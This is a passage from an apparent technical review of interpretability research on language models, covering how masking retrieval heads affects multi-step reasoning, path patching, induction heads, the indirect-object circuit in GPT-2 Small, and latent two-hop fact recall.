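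In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) invented facts about made-up words and asked questions that needed two to six lookups, where each step determined what the model had to look up next. When they replaced a written intermediate answer in Qwen3-4B's reasoning with a different one, the final answer changed to the one implied by the replacement 88.2% of the time.

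They then left the text unchanged and replaced the residual stream at the intermediate answer's tokens with values from a run in which the model had written the other answer. At layer 8 of 36, this produced the implied final answer 76.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% when they put the same values at a random position, so the model was using the content of that step. Changing the original fact in the prompt in the same way worked 83% of the time.

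Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that editing text overstates how much models depend on their written steps. But replacing the residual stream at layer 8 leaves the old information in the layers below, where later tokens may already have attended to it. This could explain some of the difference between the two methods' results. Both methods show that a small model can depend heavily on written steps when each lookup needs the result of the one before.

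### Applying these results to the masking tests

These experiments suggest that models rely on a written step most when they cannot easily get the information elsewhere. In the newspaper question, both numbers needed for step 3 are in the main question, but the model must get the $36 needed for step 4 from the earlier answers or recalculate it. A wrong earlier answer should therefore harm step 4 more than step 3. Ma and colleagues could check this by reporting results for the two steps separately.

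The same reasoning suggests that written errors explain more of the damage from masking the recall heads than from masking the retrieval heads. A recalled fact is usually not in the main question, so if the masked model wrongly writes that people talk with their hands, it can reach "mouth" at the next step only by ignoring what it wrote and recalling the right fact with its recall heads still masked. A retrieved fact is always in the question, so a model with working heads would have a good chance of finding it again.

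Yet masking either set affected every later inference, logic and decision-making answer in Llama. Suppose masking the retrieval heads made every early answer wrong, and each written error had an 88% chance of spoiling the later answer, as in the made-up lookup questions. If the answers were independent, the chance that these errors alone would spoil all of 30 later answers would be 0.88³⁰, or about 2%. With only ten answers, it would be about 28%. Since the number of later answers is unknown, written errors alone remain a possible explanation, but shared heads or general damage probably contributed.

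### What each route would mean for a hierarchy

If written errors explain most of the drop, the later step fails mainly because it relies on an earlier sentence that contains an error. Typing "$45" into the prompt of an intact model would produce much the same result, so the experiment would not show how the heads are connected.

If shared heads explain the wrong later answer, the retrieval heads also take part in the later step. Both steps would then need these heads, but that would not show that one function depends on the other. To show that calculation heads use the output of retrieval heads, researchers would have to trace information from one to the other within a forward pass.

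If general damage explains the wrong answer, the later step does not specifically depend on retrieval, because masking the same number of other heads in those layers would do about as much harm. All three routes may contribute to the same score. Only the part of the direct effect that exceeds the effect of masking as many random heads in the same layers is a reason to look for a connection between retrieval heads and calculation heads.

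## Experiments on retrieval heads and multi-step reasoning

The dependence test in *Cognitive Mirrors* had no random-head control and covered only one text model. Other researchers have masked retrieval heads in several model families and compared the results with those from masking random heads, and some have masked heads chosen for their role in reasoning. Most of these researchers weren't asking whether inference depends on retrieval, but their experiments give some idea of whether a model that can't retrieve can still reason, and whether a model can retrieve normally and still fail to reason.

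### Written reasoning and direct answers

Wu and colleagues tested their copying heads on needle-in-a-haystack questions they had not used to find the heads. In one, the needle was a statement that the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. When they masked some of the heads, a model's answer might include the sandwich but leave out the park. When they masked more, the model made up another answer, such as going to the beach. With 50 heads masked, about 5% of the total, every model scored below 50, while masking random heads had a much smaller effect. The wrong answers were still fluent English, so the models had not lost their general command of language.

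The researchers also had GPT-4 write questions about paragraphs from recent news articles, which were unlikely to be in the tested model's training data. Masking retrieval heads lowered the model's F1 score, a measure of word overlap with the right answer, by up to 23.1%. Masking random heads made no significant difference.

They then tested reasoning in Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on three question sets: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), MuSiQue (questions that need several facts) and GSM8K. The model answered each set twice, once with a written chain of thought and once with only the answer. Masking the retrieval heads significantly lowered its scores when it wrote out its reasoning, but masking either retrieval heads or random heads made little difference when it answered directly.

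The model's direct answers did not get worse, as they should have if masking had disrupted the whole model. It could evidently still parse the questions and reply in a usable form, so the harm seems to come from something specific it does while writing a solution.

Wu and colleagues suggest that masking had little effect on direct answers because the model drew them mainly from knowledge stored in its feedforward blocks. That is plausible for MMLU but not for GSM8K, where the numbers appear only in the question. A model of this size probably solves few GSM8K problems without writing out the steps, so its score would have had little room to fall.

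A written solution also requires many more retrievals than a direct answer. If masking made each retrieval fail 5% of the time, an answer that needed one retrieval would succeed 95% of the time, but a solution that needed ten would succeed only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). A mild impairment could therefore disrupt written reasoning while hardly affecting direct answers.

In the typical errors that the researchers inspected, the model missed important information in the question and made something up instead. In the newspaper question, a similar error would be calculating the discount from the wrong price. These errors suggest that the model failed to get the right facts, but they don't show whether it could have reasoned correctly with them.

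### Masking different heads at each token

Wu and colleagues masked the same list of heads throughout an answer. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the copying test to each token separately and found that the active heads kept changing. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 13 heads were copying at an average step, but 238 of the 1,024 heads copied at least once. Of the heads active at either of two neighbouring tokens, only about 28% were active at both.

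To mask the heads active at a given moment, the researchers ran the model twice for every token. In the first run, they noted which heads were copying, then discarded the token the model produced. In the second, they masked those heads and let the model produce the token again. For comparison, they masked the same average number of heads, chosen either from the top of a fixed ranking or at random.

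The needle was a random string of characters, which the model had to reproduce exactly. Masking the active heads made Llama 3.1 8B fail at nearly every text length and needle position, while masking the fixed or random heads made it fail only at some. In another test, with 5,000-token texts, accuracy fell from 100% to zero as the number of masked active heads rose to 20. Other heads started copying in their place, including several from the top of the fixed ranking, but they did not make up for the loss.

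The comparison somewhat favours the changing set, because over a whole answer it can include many more heads than the fixed list of 13. It also consists, by definition, of heads that are copying the right token at that moment. Still, the result shows that a short fixed list leaves out heads the model uses, so if a model can still reason with such a list masked, its reasoning might still depend on retrieval.

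Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment on HotpotQA, where the model has to combine facts from different parts of a text. For example, a question might name a film and ask where its director was born. Since the answer often isn't copied directly from the text, they counted a head as active if enough of its attention went to the relevant facts, ignoring attention to the first and most recent tokens. As before, masking the active heads lowered the F1 score far more than masking fixed or random heads.

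A wrong answer here could mean that the model failed to find the director's name, failed to find the birthplace, or found both but failed to connect them. The researchers scored only the final answer, so the HotpotQA results show that the model needs these heads to answer multi-step questions but don't show which step fails without them.

Another of their experiments avoids damage to the network altogether. They left every head working but hid the text from the model, apart from short passages around the places that a few selected heads attended to most. The model could therefore reason normally, but only with the passages those heads had picked out. These are the percentages of HotpotQA questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered exactly right:

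| How the researchers chose the heads | 5 heads | 10 heads | 20 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted to be active at that step | 45.6% | 28.6% | 29.2% |
| Fixed ranking | 39.8% | 28.0% | 28.2% |
| Random, chosen anew each time | 27.2% | 28.0% | 27.4% |

With no text, the model got 25.2% right, presumably from memory or by guessing. With five well-chosen heads it did much better, so retrieval heads do point to text that the model needs to answer. The advantage almost disappeared with ten or twenty heads, which Lin and colleagues attribute to interference from heads that were not retrieving at that moment. In the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, the fixed heads did better than the predicted ones (42.8% versus 38.4%).

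The researchers masked no heads, so general damage to the model cannot explain these differences. But they used the selected heads only to decide which text to show the model. Any head could then have attended to that text, so the experiment does not show whether reasoning heads use the retrieval heads' outputs.

### Counting records in a long text

Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, come closest to scoring retrieval and a later step separately. They scattered records, each giving a city and its score, through a long text and asked the model how many records there were. To count correctly, a model must find every record and keep track of how many it has found.

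Models that first listed the records in a chain of thought did much better than models that answered at once. On texts of about 1,000 tokens, the typical accuracy of direct answers fell from 100% with three records to 30% with ten and 0% with twenty. Across all text lengths (up to 20,000 tokens) and record counts (up to twenty), writing out the reasoning improved average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model.

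The researchers studied the internal process in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, using texts of about 10,000 tokens. They describe it as a three-stage pathway that retrieves the next record, updates a record of progress, and reads off the total.

For the first stage, the researchers looked for heads that attend to the next record just before the model writes it. They scored each head by the share of its attention that goes to that record. This is similar to the query-focused score, but measured just before each list item instead of over the question. They ranked the heads on one set of texts and masked them on another, so heads could not look important merely because they were selected on the test texts.

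In ten of these test texts, the researchers let Qwen3-8B list all but the last record, then masked heads from that point to the end of the answer:

| Heads masked in Qwen3-8B | Last record correct | Final count correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 64 retrieval heads | At least 90% | 0% |
| 128 retrieval heads | 40% | 0% |
| 128 random heads from the same layers | 90% | 63% |

With 64 retrieval heads masked, the model still found the last record in at least nine of the ten texts but never gave the right total. Masking 64 random heads from the same layers left 86.7% of the totals correct. This is the clearest case in these studies of a later step failing while retrieval still works, although the experiment used only ten texts.

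Since the masked heads were retrieval heads, the result is hard to explain as a failure of a separate counting mechanism. The heads may also look back over the written list when the model works out the total. In that case, the model would have lost the ability to retrieve from its own list but not from the original text. The masked model might also have kept listing records or failed to give a readable number, either of which would count as a wrong total. The researchers noticed that after they masked small sets of heads, some later heads paid more attention to the next record. This resembles self-repair, though they did not test whether it kept the retrieval accurate.

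Masking 128 random heads, 11% of the model's heads, hardly affected retrieval of the last record but made more than a third of the totals wrong. The 118 retrieval heads in *Cognitive Mirrors* made up about the same share. If this difference between retrieval and totals holds more widely, later steps are more fragile than retrieval, and a control that measures only retrieval would underestimate the general damage to those steps.

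Shan and colleagues used two further tasks. In one, the model had to give the city and score in a particular record, such as the seventh. In the other, it had to count only the records about cities or only those about flowers. The researchers again chose the heads and tested them on different texts, this time with about 80 to 95 test cases for each combination of model and task. These figures show how often the model wrote the correct next city or flower in its reasoning:

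| Task | Model | Heads masked | Retrieval heads masked | Random heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a numbered record | Qwen3-8B | 128 | 10.9% | 98.1% |
| Find a numbered record | Gemma-4-E4B | 8 | 44.7% | 87.9% |
| Count one category | Qwen3-8B | 128 | 16.5% | 91.3% |
| Count one category | Gemma-4-E4B | 8 | 17.6% | 53.6% |

The random heads came from the same layers as the retrieval heads, so their position in the network cannot explain these gaps. The table is therefore better evidence that the heads retrieve records than the single-step results in *Cognitive Mirrors* are for that study's retrieval heads. However, the figures measure the next item in the list rather than the final answer, so they do not show how much a failed retrieval harmed later steps.

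### Progress, retrieval and the written list

For the second stage, the researchers asked what determines which record the model looks for next. They used unnumbered lists so that the model could not read its place from the numbers. They then copied the residual stream from one item's tokens to another's, for example from the sixth item to the fifth. The model would normally write the sixth record next, but after this change it often skipped to the seventh, as if it had already listed six.

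The model skipped ahead in this way in 24 of 30 trials with Qwen3-8B and 21 of 30 with Gemma-4-E4B. As a control, the researchers replaced the fifth item's values with its own unchanged values, and the model skipped ahead in none of the Qwen trials and two of the Gemma trials. In nearly all the trials where the model skipped ahead, it then continued correctly to the next record without further intervention.

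So what the model has already listed guides what it looks for next, and later steps depend on what it finds. This does not fit a simple hierarchy in which retrieval comes first and more advanced functions use its results.

But the copied values included the city's name as well as any measure of progress, as Shan and colleagues acknowledge. If the sixth city was Lisbon, the model might have looked for the record that comes after Lisbon in the text, which requires no internal count.

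To study the third stage, the researchers kept the model's finished list and erased one source of information at a time. They set the model's values at the relevant tokens to zero in every layer and asked it for the total:

| Information erased | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 70% |
| The records in the original text | 97% | 70% |
| The model's whole chain of thought | 1% | 15% |

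Once the model had written its list, it no longer needed the records in the original text. When the researchers told the models to write plain bullet lists, erasing the original records did lower accuracy, from 100% to 91% in Qwen and from 79% to 62% in Gemma, but erasing the list lowered it far more.

If retrieval fails and a record is missing from the written list, the model can therefore count the list correctly and still give the wrong total. Small transformers that the researchers trained from scratch behaved similarly. In one of them, erasing the target characters in the input reduced accuracy on the next list item from 96% to 21%, but erasing them after the list was complete left the accuracy of the final count at 95%.

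Shan and colleagues also masked heads in models that gave a total immediately, without writing a list. Masking 32 retrieval heads in Qwen3-8B changed its answer by 54.5% of the true count on average, compared with 4.0% for random heads from the same layers. In Gemma-4-E4B, masking six retrieval heads changed the answer by 24.7%, compared with 6.0% for random heads. So direct answers can depend heavily on retrieval heads, at least when the information is only in the prompt. This suggests Wu and colleagues' contrast had more to do with where the model got its information than with whether it wrote out its reasoning. The effect was less consistent on the two other tasks, where direct answers were right only 13% to 29% of the time even with no heads masked.

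### Heads chosen for deduction

Researchers can also start with heads that contribute to reasoning and mask those. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, studied four models with up to 14 billion parameters on puzzles made of rules and facts, with letters standing for the facts. Suppose the model has established A, F and K, and one rule is that F and K together imply E. To write the next step, the model must choose a first premise, decide whether to add a second, and choose a rule.

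To find the heads behind each of these choices, the researchers made pairs of prompts that differed in a fact or a rule, so that the right choice differed as well. They ran the model on the altered prompt but restored one head's output from the original. The effect of head h is

effect(h) = average of [P(original choice, with h restored) − P(original choice, without restoring h)]

where P is the probability that the model assigns to the choice on the altered prompt. If restoring a head raises this probability from 10% to 40%, its effect is 30 points. The researchers call a head a reading head if restoring it at the tokens of the changed fact or rule has a large effect. If restoring it at the token just before the choice has a large effect, they call it a decision head. In Llama 3.1 8B, a single decision head had an effect of more than 30 points on the choice of rule.

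Reading heads were in lower layers than decision heads in all four models. *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits* describes this as a hierarchy in which lower layers retrieve facts and rules and higher layers combine them. But the method itself would tend to produce this order, because a head's output at the tokens of a rule can influence a choice later in the text only if a head in a higher layer carries it there.

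For the masking test, the researchers grouped the strongest reading heads and decision heads by choice, with one group per choice. Each of the three groups contained about 1% of the model's heads, for about 3% in total. As a control, they masked a random 3% of heads and averaged the results over three draws.

Masking any one group hurt the models' performance on the puzzles much more than masking three times as many random heads did, and masking all three groups reduced the share of correct steps to almost zero. Results were similar on two established tests of logical reasoning. With all three groups masked, Phi-4 still wrote its reasoning in the required format but got only 44.6% right on ProntoQA, where guessing between the two possible answers would give 50%, and 29.2% on ProofWriter, where guessing among three would give 33%.

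On MMLU, masking a single group did about as much harm as masking a random 3% of heads. The random set was three times larger, so the deduction heads still mattered more per head. The models could still read exam questions and answer many of them while their deductive reasoning was badly impaired, which is evidence that logical reasoning can fail without a general breakdown. Masking all three groups lowered MMLU scores considerably more than masking random heads. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the models also use these heads to answer general knowledge questions. The groups may also partly replace one another on such questions, so that performance suffers only when all of them are masked.

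However, a good MMLU score does not show that the model could still retrieve the rules in a puzzle. MMLU questions are short, while the puzzles contain 8 to 18 facts and rules, and the model has to find the right one. Each masked group included reading heads, so the model may have failed because it could not find the rule. In Llama 3.1 8B, three heads read facts, rules and the conditions of rules, so all three groups probably included them.

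The researchers could separate these explanations by masking only the decision heads and asking the model to quote the rule about F and K. If it could quote the rule but no longer apply it, reasoning would have failed with retrieval intact. They could then mask only the reading heads, but the result would be harder to interpret because a model that cannot find a rule cannot apply it, even if its decision heads still work.

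### Heads that combine information and heads that preserve it

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, classified heads without testing them on tasks such as retrieval or rule selection. They recorded the size of each head's output at every token while a model solved ten GSM8K problems. For each pair of heads, they then estimated how well the two output sizes at one token together predicted both sizes at the next.

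Some of this predictive information is available from either head alone, and some only from both together. A lamp controlled by two switches gives an idea of the second case. Knowing the position of one switch does not reveal whether the lamp is on, but knowing both does. The researchers call a head composition-oriented if more of its information is of this joint kind, and preservation-oriented if more of it is shared by both heads:

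orientation(h) = composition(h) − preservation(h)

Both scores are averages over all pairs that include head h. In Qwen3-8B, composition-oriented heads were mostly in the middle layers, and preservation-oriented heads were nearer the bottom and top.

They then masked more and more heads in Gemma 3 12B. Masking the most composition-oriented heads first lowered accuracy the most, masking random heads had a moderate effect, and masking the most preservation-oriented heads first had the least effect. They report the same trend in four other models.

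The researchers describe the preservation-oriented components as parts that preserve and "route" information, but they do not test whether these heads retrieve anything. The scores use only the size of a head's output, which does not show where the head attends or what information it moves. If these heads did perform retrieval, the result would be surprising, because it would imply that retrieval heads matter less for reasoning than random heads.

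Some retrieval heads may also count as composition-oriented. In Llama 3.1 8B, *Cognitive Mirrors* found retrieval heads mainly in the middle layers, where Zhang and colleagues found most of the composition-oriented heads. Comparing the two lists for the same model would show how much they overlap. Without that comparison, or a retrieval test on the masked models, these results cannot show whether reasoning failed because retrieval failed.

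### Retrieval as a precondition

In these experiments, models gave worse multi-step answers when they needed information from the prompt and researchers masked the heads that retrieve it. In several model families, masking these heads did more harm than masking random heads. In this limited sense, reasoning over a prompt requires retrieval, as it would for any system that has to look up facts before using them.

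Qwen3-8B had to find the original records to write its list, but once the list was finished, it could count the items just as well after Shan and colleagues erased the records. Similarly, a model that has correctly written the price and the discount percentage may no longer need to find them in the newspaper question. It still needs to read what it wrote, and it may use the same heads for this as for finding information in the question.

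None of the experiments tests this by giving a model the correct intermediate facts while its retrieval heads are masked. The counting task would suit such a test, because researchers could let the intact model write a complete list and then mask the retrieval heads only when it has to give the total. As a control, they could mask random heads from the same layers. The experiment with 64 heads came close, but the masked model had to write the last item itself before counting.

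If the model still failed much more often with retrieval heads masked than with random heads masked, the retrieval heads might be reading the list or supplying information that other heads use to count its items.

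## How one head's output feeds another within a forward pass

Masking can show that an answer depends on the retrieval heads, but not which other components use the information those heads deliver. To find that out, researchers have to follow the information from one head to another while the model produces a single token. They have done this in detail for a few simple tasks and more loosely for questions that combine two facts.

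### Queries, keys and values

A head computes its queries, keys and values from the residual stream, so an earlier head can influence it through any of the three. Elhage and colleagues call these Q-, K- and V-composition. In the newspaper question, they might work like this:

| Connection through | What the earlier head does | What the later head does |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Copies the 80 to a new position | Moves the 80 on from there |
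| Keys | Marks the 80 as a price | Finds it when searching for a price |
| Queries | Records, at the current position, that the next step needs a price | Searches for a price instead of a percentage |

The number passes through the earlier head only when the connection is through the values. In the other two cases, the earlier head affects where the later head attends, and the later head copies the 80 directly from the question. Checking only the earlier head's output for the 80 would miss both cases.

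Two heads connected through values act much like a single head. If one moves information from position 3 to position 7 with a weight of 0.9, and the other moves it from 7 to 12 with a weight of 0.8, together they move it from 3 to 12 with a weight of 0.72.

Elhage and colleagues also estimated from the weights alone how strongly two heads could be connected. For a connection from head A to the keys of head B, their score is

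‖W_QK(B) · W_OV(A)‖ / (‖W_QK(B)‖ · ‖W_OV(A)‖)

where W_QK combines B's query and key matrices, W_OV combines A's value and output matrices, and ‖ ‖ measures the overall size of a matrix. If B's keys ignore everything A can write, the score is zero. In a small model with two layers, the researchers first found that only one head in the lower layer had a strong connection to the heads above it. They later discovered a bug in their code and reported that the model contained more composition than they had thought. Even a correct score shows only what B could read from A, not whether B uses it on a particular prompt.

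### An induction head, step by step

Induction heads continue a pattern that has already appeared in the text. Suppose the text so far is "Mrs Patel thanked Mrs" and each word is one token. An induction head makes "Patel" a more probable next token, but it depends on the output of a head in a lower layer.

A previous-token head in a lower layer attends at each position to the token just before it and writes information about that token into the residual stream. At "Patel", it records that the preceding token was "Mrs". In a higher layer, the induction head's query at the second "Mrs" matches the key at "Patel" because that key contains this record. The induction head then copies the value at that position, which is "Patel".

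With invented attention scores, the step looks like this:

| Token | What the previous-token head recorded | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mrs | Nothing useful | 0 | 2% |
| Patel | Follows "Mrs" | 4 | 95% |
| thanked | Follows "Patel" | 0 | 2% |
| Mrs | Follows "thanked" | 0 | 2% |

The 95% comes from the softmax, e⁴ / (e⁴ + 3). If a researcher masked the previous-token head, all four scores would be 0 and each token would get 25%. The induction head would be undamaged, but it could no longer pick out "Patel".

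The induction head relies on another head's output to attend to "Patel", but its attention pattern does not show this dependence. Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads also work on repeated sequences of random tokens, so familiar phrases cannot explain the behaviour.

The same behaviour could come from a connection through the queries. A lower head could find the first "Mrs" and pass on its position, and the higher head could then attend to the next position. However, *Induction heads*, an illustrated online explanation, points out that some models use position only to compute attention weights. Heads in these models cannot copy a position from one token to another, so this version would work only if the model worked out the positions again. We therefore can't tell from the model's behaviour alone how its heads are connected.

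### Path patching

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced a way to test a single connection, called path patching, in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Suppose A is a retrieval head in the newspaper question and B is a calculation head in a higher layer. The test would have four steps:

1. Run the model on the original question, with the price at $80, and save the output of every head.
2. Run it on an altered question, with the price at $60, and save A's output.
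3. Run the original question again, but let B receive A's output from the altered question. Keep the other heads between A and B at their original values, so that the change cannot reach B through them.
4. Let the layers after B respond normally and measure how the answer changes.

45% of $60 is $27, so if B uses the price from A, "27" should become more probable and "36" less probable.

Masking A can't test this connection because it removes A's output from every component that might use it. For example, a feedforward block might use the 80 that A delivers, while B copies the 80 directly from the question. Masking A would then make the answer wrong even though B never used A's output. Patching only the connection from A to B would leave the answer at $36.

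Path patching has limits too. In Wang and colleagues' version, a path from A to B can pass through feedforward blocks, which may change the information on the way. If patching one head leaves the answer unchanged, another head may be supplying B with the same number, so it is safer to patch whole groups of heads at once. The result also depends on what was changed in the prompt. Changing the price can show whether B gets the price from A, but not whether A marks the number as a price, because $60 is a price too.

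### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues used path patching to explain how GPT-2 Small, which has 144 heads, completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference between their logits was 3.56.

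For the altered sentences, the researchers replaced the names with three unrelated ones. They looked for heads that directly affected the answer, then for heads that affected those, and so on back towards the input. These are the main groups, in the order in which the model uses them:

| Heads | Where they act | What they do | How the next group uses their output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | The word after the first "John" | Record that "John" came just before | Through the keys of the induction heads |
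| Induction and duplicate-token heads | The second "John" | Record where "John" appeared earlier | Through the values of the S-inhibition heads |
| S-inhibition heads | The final "to" | Bring this information to the end of the sentence | Through the queries of the name movers |
| Name movers | The final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and copy it | Directly, as a higher logit for "Mary" |

(The S stands for the subject, "John".) Here the induction heads help the model avoid a repeated name, whereas in the Patel example they help it predict one.

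All three kinds of composition appear in this circuit. When the researchers patched the connection between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers' queries, the name movers attended more to "John" and less to "Mary". This result shows how one group of heads affects the other, which is much more specific than showing that the model needs both.

The information passed between the groups was mostly about position. When the researchers changed the position that the induction and duplicate-token heads recorded for the earlier "John", the logit difference fell by at least 88% of the drop they got from patching the S-inhibition heads directly. When they changed the name but kept the position, the effect was less than 8% as large. So one head can depend on another for where to attend without receiving the content from it.

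The name movers work much like the retrieval heads that Wu and colleagues identified, since they attend to a word in the prompt while the model writes it. But they act last, because other heads must identify the repeated name before the name movers can copy the right one. In this circuit, retrieval depends on an earlier selection step, although the terms "low-level" and "high-order" suggest the opposite order.

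The circuit also led to a successful prediction. If the model avoids repeated names, repeating the right name should make it choose the wrong one more often. When the researchers added a sentence that repeated the right name, such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the model did so only 0.4% of the time.

Even so, the explanation is incomplete. The 26 heads in the circuit reproduced 87% of the full model's logit difference when the researchers replaced all the other heads with their average outputs. But when they also removed certain sets of heads from both the circuit and the full model, the logit differences of the two were up to 3.09 apart, nearly as much as the full model's original logit difference of 3.56. The full model evidently uses some components for the task that the circuit leaves out,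 even though the 26 heads include the backup heads. The researchers also did not trace the feedforward blocks, and the model failed when they removed all the feedforward blocks after the first layer.

### Questions that combine two facts

A model asked for the capital of the country where someone was born has to find the country and then its capital, unless it has already learned the combined fact. Researchers call this a two-hop question and the country the bridge entity. If the model answers without writing the country down, the result of the first hop has to be passed to the second inside the network. The facts usually come from training, not from the prompt, so experiments with such questions involve knowledge recall rather than retrieval.

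In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) used 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. To test the first hop, they changed the song in the prompt from "Thriller" to "Superstition" and checked whether Stevie Wonder's name became more prominent in the residual stream. To test the second, they strengthened the signal for his name and checked whether the model's answer moved closer to the one it gives when the prompt names him directly.

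The first test succeeded in about 70% of cases and the second in about 60%. Both succeeded in about 40%, where chance would give 25%. If the two results were unrelated, both would succeed in about 42% of cases (0.7 × 0.6), so the average does not suggest that success on one hop makes success on the other more likely. Results varied widely by type of question, and for up to 23% of types, both tests succeeded more than 80% of the time. Larger models did better on the first hop but not on the second.

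In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for the layers where each hop takes place. One of their prompts was "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They removed questions that a model could still answer with part of the wording missing, as in "The spouse of Imagine is". To see what a model had worked out at a given layer, they used Patchscopes, which inserts a vector from the residual stream into a second prompt that leads the model to describe it.

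For questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the average layers (out of 32) were:

| Event | Average layer |
|---|---|
| John Lennon first readable at "Imagine" | 8.9 |
| Relevant information first detected moving to the last word | 10.2 |
| Yoko Ono first readable at the last word | 13.5 |

One would expect this order if the second hop used the result of the first. The researchers detected the movement of information partly by blocking attention from "Imagine" to the last word in seven layers at a time, which often changed the answer. But they could read the bridge entity at "Imagine" in only 46% of the questions that this model answered correctly. In the rest, either the method missed it or the model found the answer another way.

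Yang and colleagues found that signs of the bridge entity became clearer in later layers, whereas Biran and colleagues found the entity in early layers. Their methods probably explain much of the difference. Yang and colleagues compared the residual stream directly with the model's vocabulary. Biran and colleagues found that this comparison tends to miss entities in the early layers, even when Patchscopes can identify them.

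Biran and colleagues suspected that models sometimes finish the first hop too late, when the remaining layers no longer contain the fact needed for the second. They took questions that a model got wrong although it knew both facts, and copied the residual stream at one position from a later layer back to an earlier one. Depending on the model and position, this produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the questions. However, they counted a success if any pair of layers worked, and a model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs, so some successes may be due to luck.

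Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a similar question. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated internal features for Texas before it produced "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found that the model used a more direct route from Dallas to Austin at the same time as the two-step route. Their method follows features rather than heads and does not explain why a head attends where it does.

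### When the second hop fails

A model that has learned two facts may still be unable to connect them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer model on artificial facts, some of which also appeared in two-hop questions. Suppose the model had learned that Ana's teacher is Ben and that Ben's city is Oslo. It could learn to name the city of Ana's teacher if the fact about Ben's city had already appeared in other two-hop questions. If that fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance however long training continued.

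By layer 5, the model had usually worked out the bridge entity, Ben. Late in training, it still usually gave the right final answer when the researchers replaced its internal representation of Ben with one from a different fact about him. Performance dropped when they replaced it with noise, so the upper layers were using the lower layers' result.

The failures reflected what the upper layers had learned. For a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into an output, so the upper layers need not learn to look up the fact themselves. When the researchers made the upper four layers share their weights with the lower four, the model could use the same knowledge twice, and it succeeded on every kind of two-hop question they tested. This result fits Biran and colleagues' explanation, although it comes from a far smaller and simpler model.

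It also complicates the labels in *Cognitive Mirrors*, because a model that recalls one fact in the lower layers and another in the upper layers may need two sets of recall heads. A list based mainly on one set would miss some heads that the later step needs.

### Do the layers form a pipeline?

The idea that a network works through simple tasks before complex ones is older than this research on two-hop questions. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019), Tenney, Das and Pavlick trained probes on different layers of BERT. Parts of speech were easiest to find in lower layers, sentence structure in later ones, and relations such as which words refer to the same person in layers after that, an order that resembles the steps in older language software. The paper also reports that the model could revise an early interpretation of a word when later layers provided more context.

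In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (2022), Niu, Lu and Penn re-examined the probing evidence and found no conclusive support for a clean separation by layer. When they accounted for token positions and differences between training runs, they found other regularities stronger than those based on depth.

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones. The models usually kept most of their accuracy, so most predictions cannot depend on the strict order of adjacent layers. The researchers proposed four broad stages, in which a model combines tokens into larger units, builds up features, forms a prediction and sharpens it. These stages are compatible with the swapping result because two adjacent layers usually belong to the same stage.

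The most direct recent challenge to a strict order is *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which used Patchscopes on questions with two to four hops. In two-hop questions, the bridge entity became readable before the answer, as in the earlier work. The four-hop results did not fit a strict sequence of hops. Llama 3 8B's final answer became readable at the last word at layer 4.2 on average, while the first bridge entity became readable at the subject of the question only at layer 5.6.

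An answer readable early could still be a guess based on the wording. For instance, a question that asks for a capital makes some cities more likely before the model has worked out the country. The researchers kept questions for which the model also knew every separate fact, but this does not rule out such guesses. They also disturbed the residual stream to see which information affected the answer. In Llama 3 8B, disturbing the early layers at the last words had much less effect than disturbing the subject, so the model may not have relied much on the early answer. In the weaker GPT-J, the last words mattered more.

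Liu and colleagues conclude that models recall many possibly relevant facts at once and select among them later, instead of completing one hop at a time. The evidence as a whole suggests that models often use an intermediate result in later layers but can also take shortcuts. How often they do each depends on the model and the question.

### Retrieval heads in the middle layers

Within a forward pass, a head can affect only higher layers, so a retrieval head in layer 25 cannot help a calculation head in layer 10 with the token the model is currently choosing. But if the retrieval head leads the model to write "80", the calculation head can use that 80 for later tokens.

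Ma and colleagues found that retrieval heads in Llama 3.1 8B are mainly in the middle layers, while calculation heads are more often in higher layers. Within a forward pass, this order allows many direct connections from retrieval heads to calculation heads and makes the reverse less likely. But this is only a tendency, and some calculation heads may be lower than some retrieval heads. Any two sets of heads are also likely to differ somewhat in average depth, whether or not they are connected.

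The two locations also come from different steps in the model's writing. Ma and colleagues identified retrieval heads from their outputs while the model wrote answers such as "$80", and calculation heads from their outputs while it wrote answers such as "$36". Their ranking therefore does not show that the retrieval heads were fetching numbers during the calculation.

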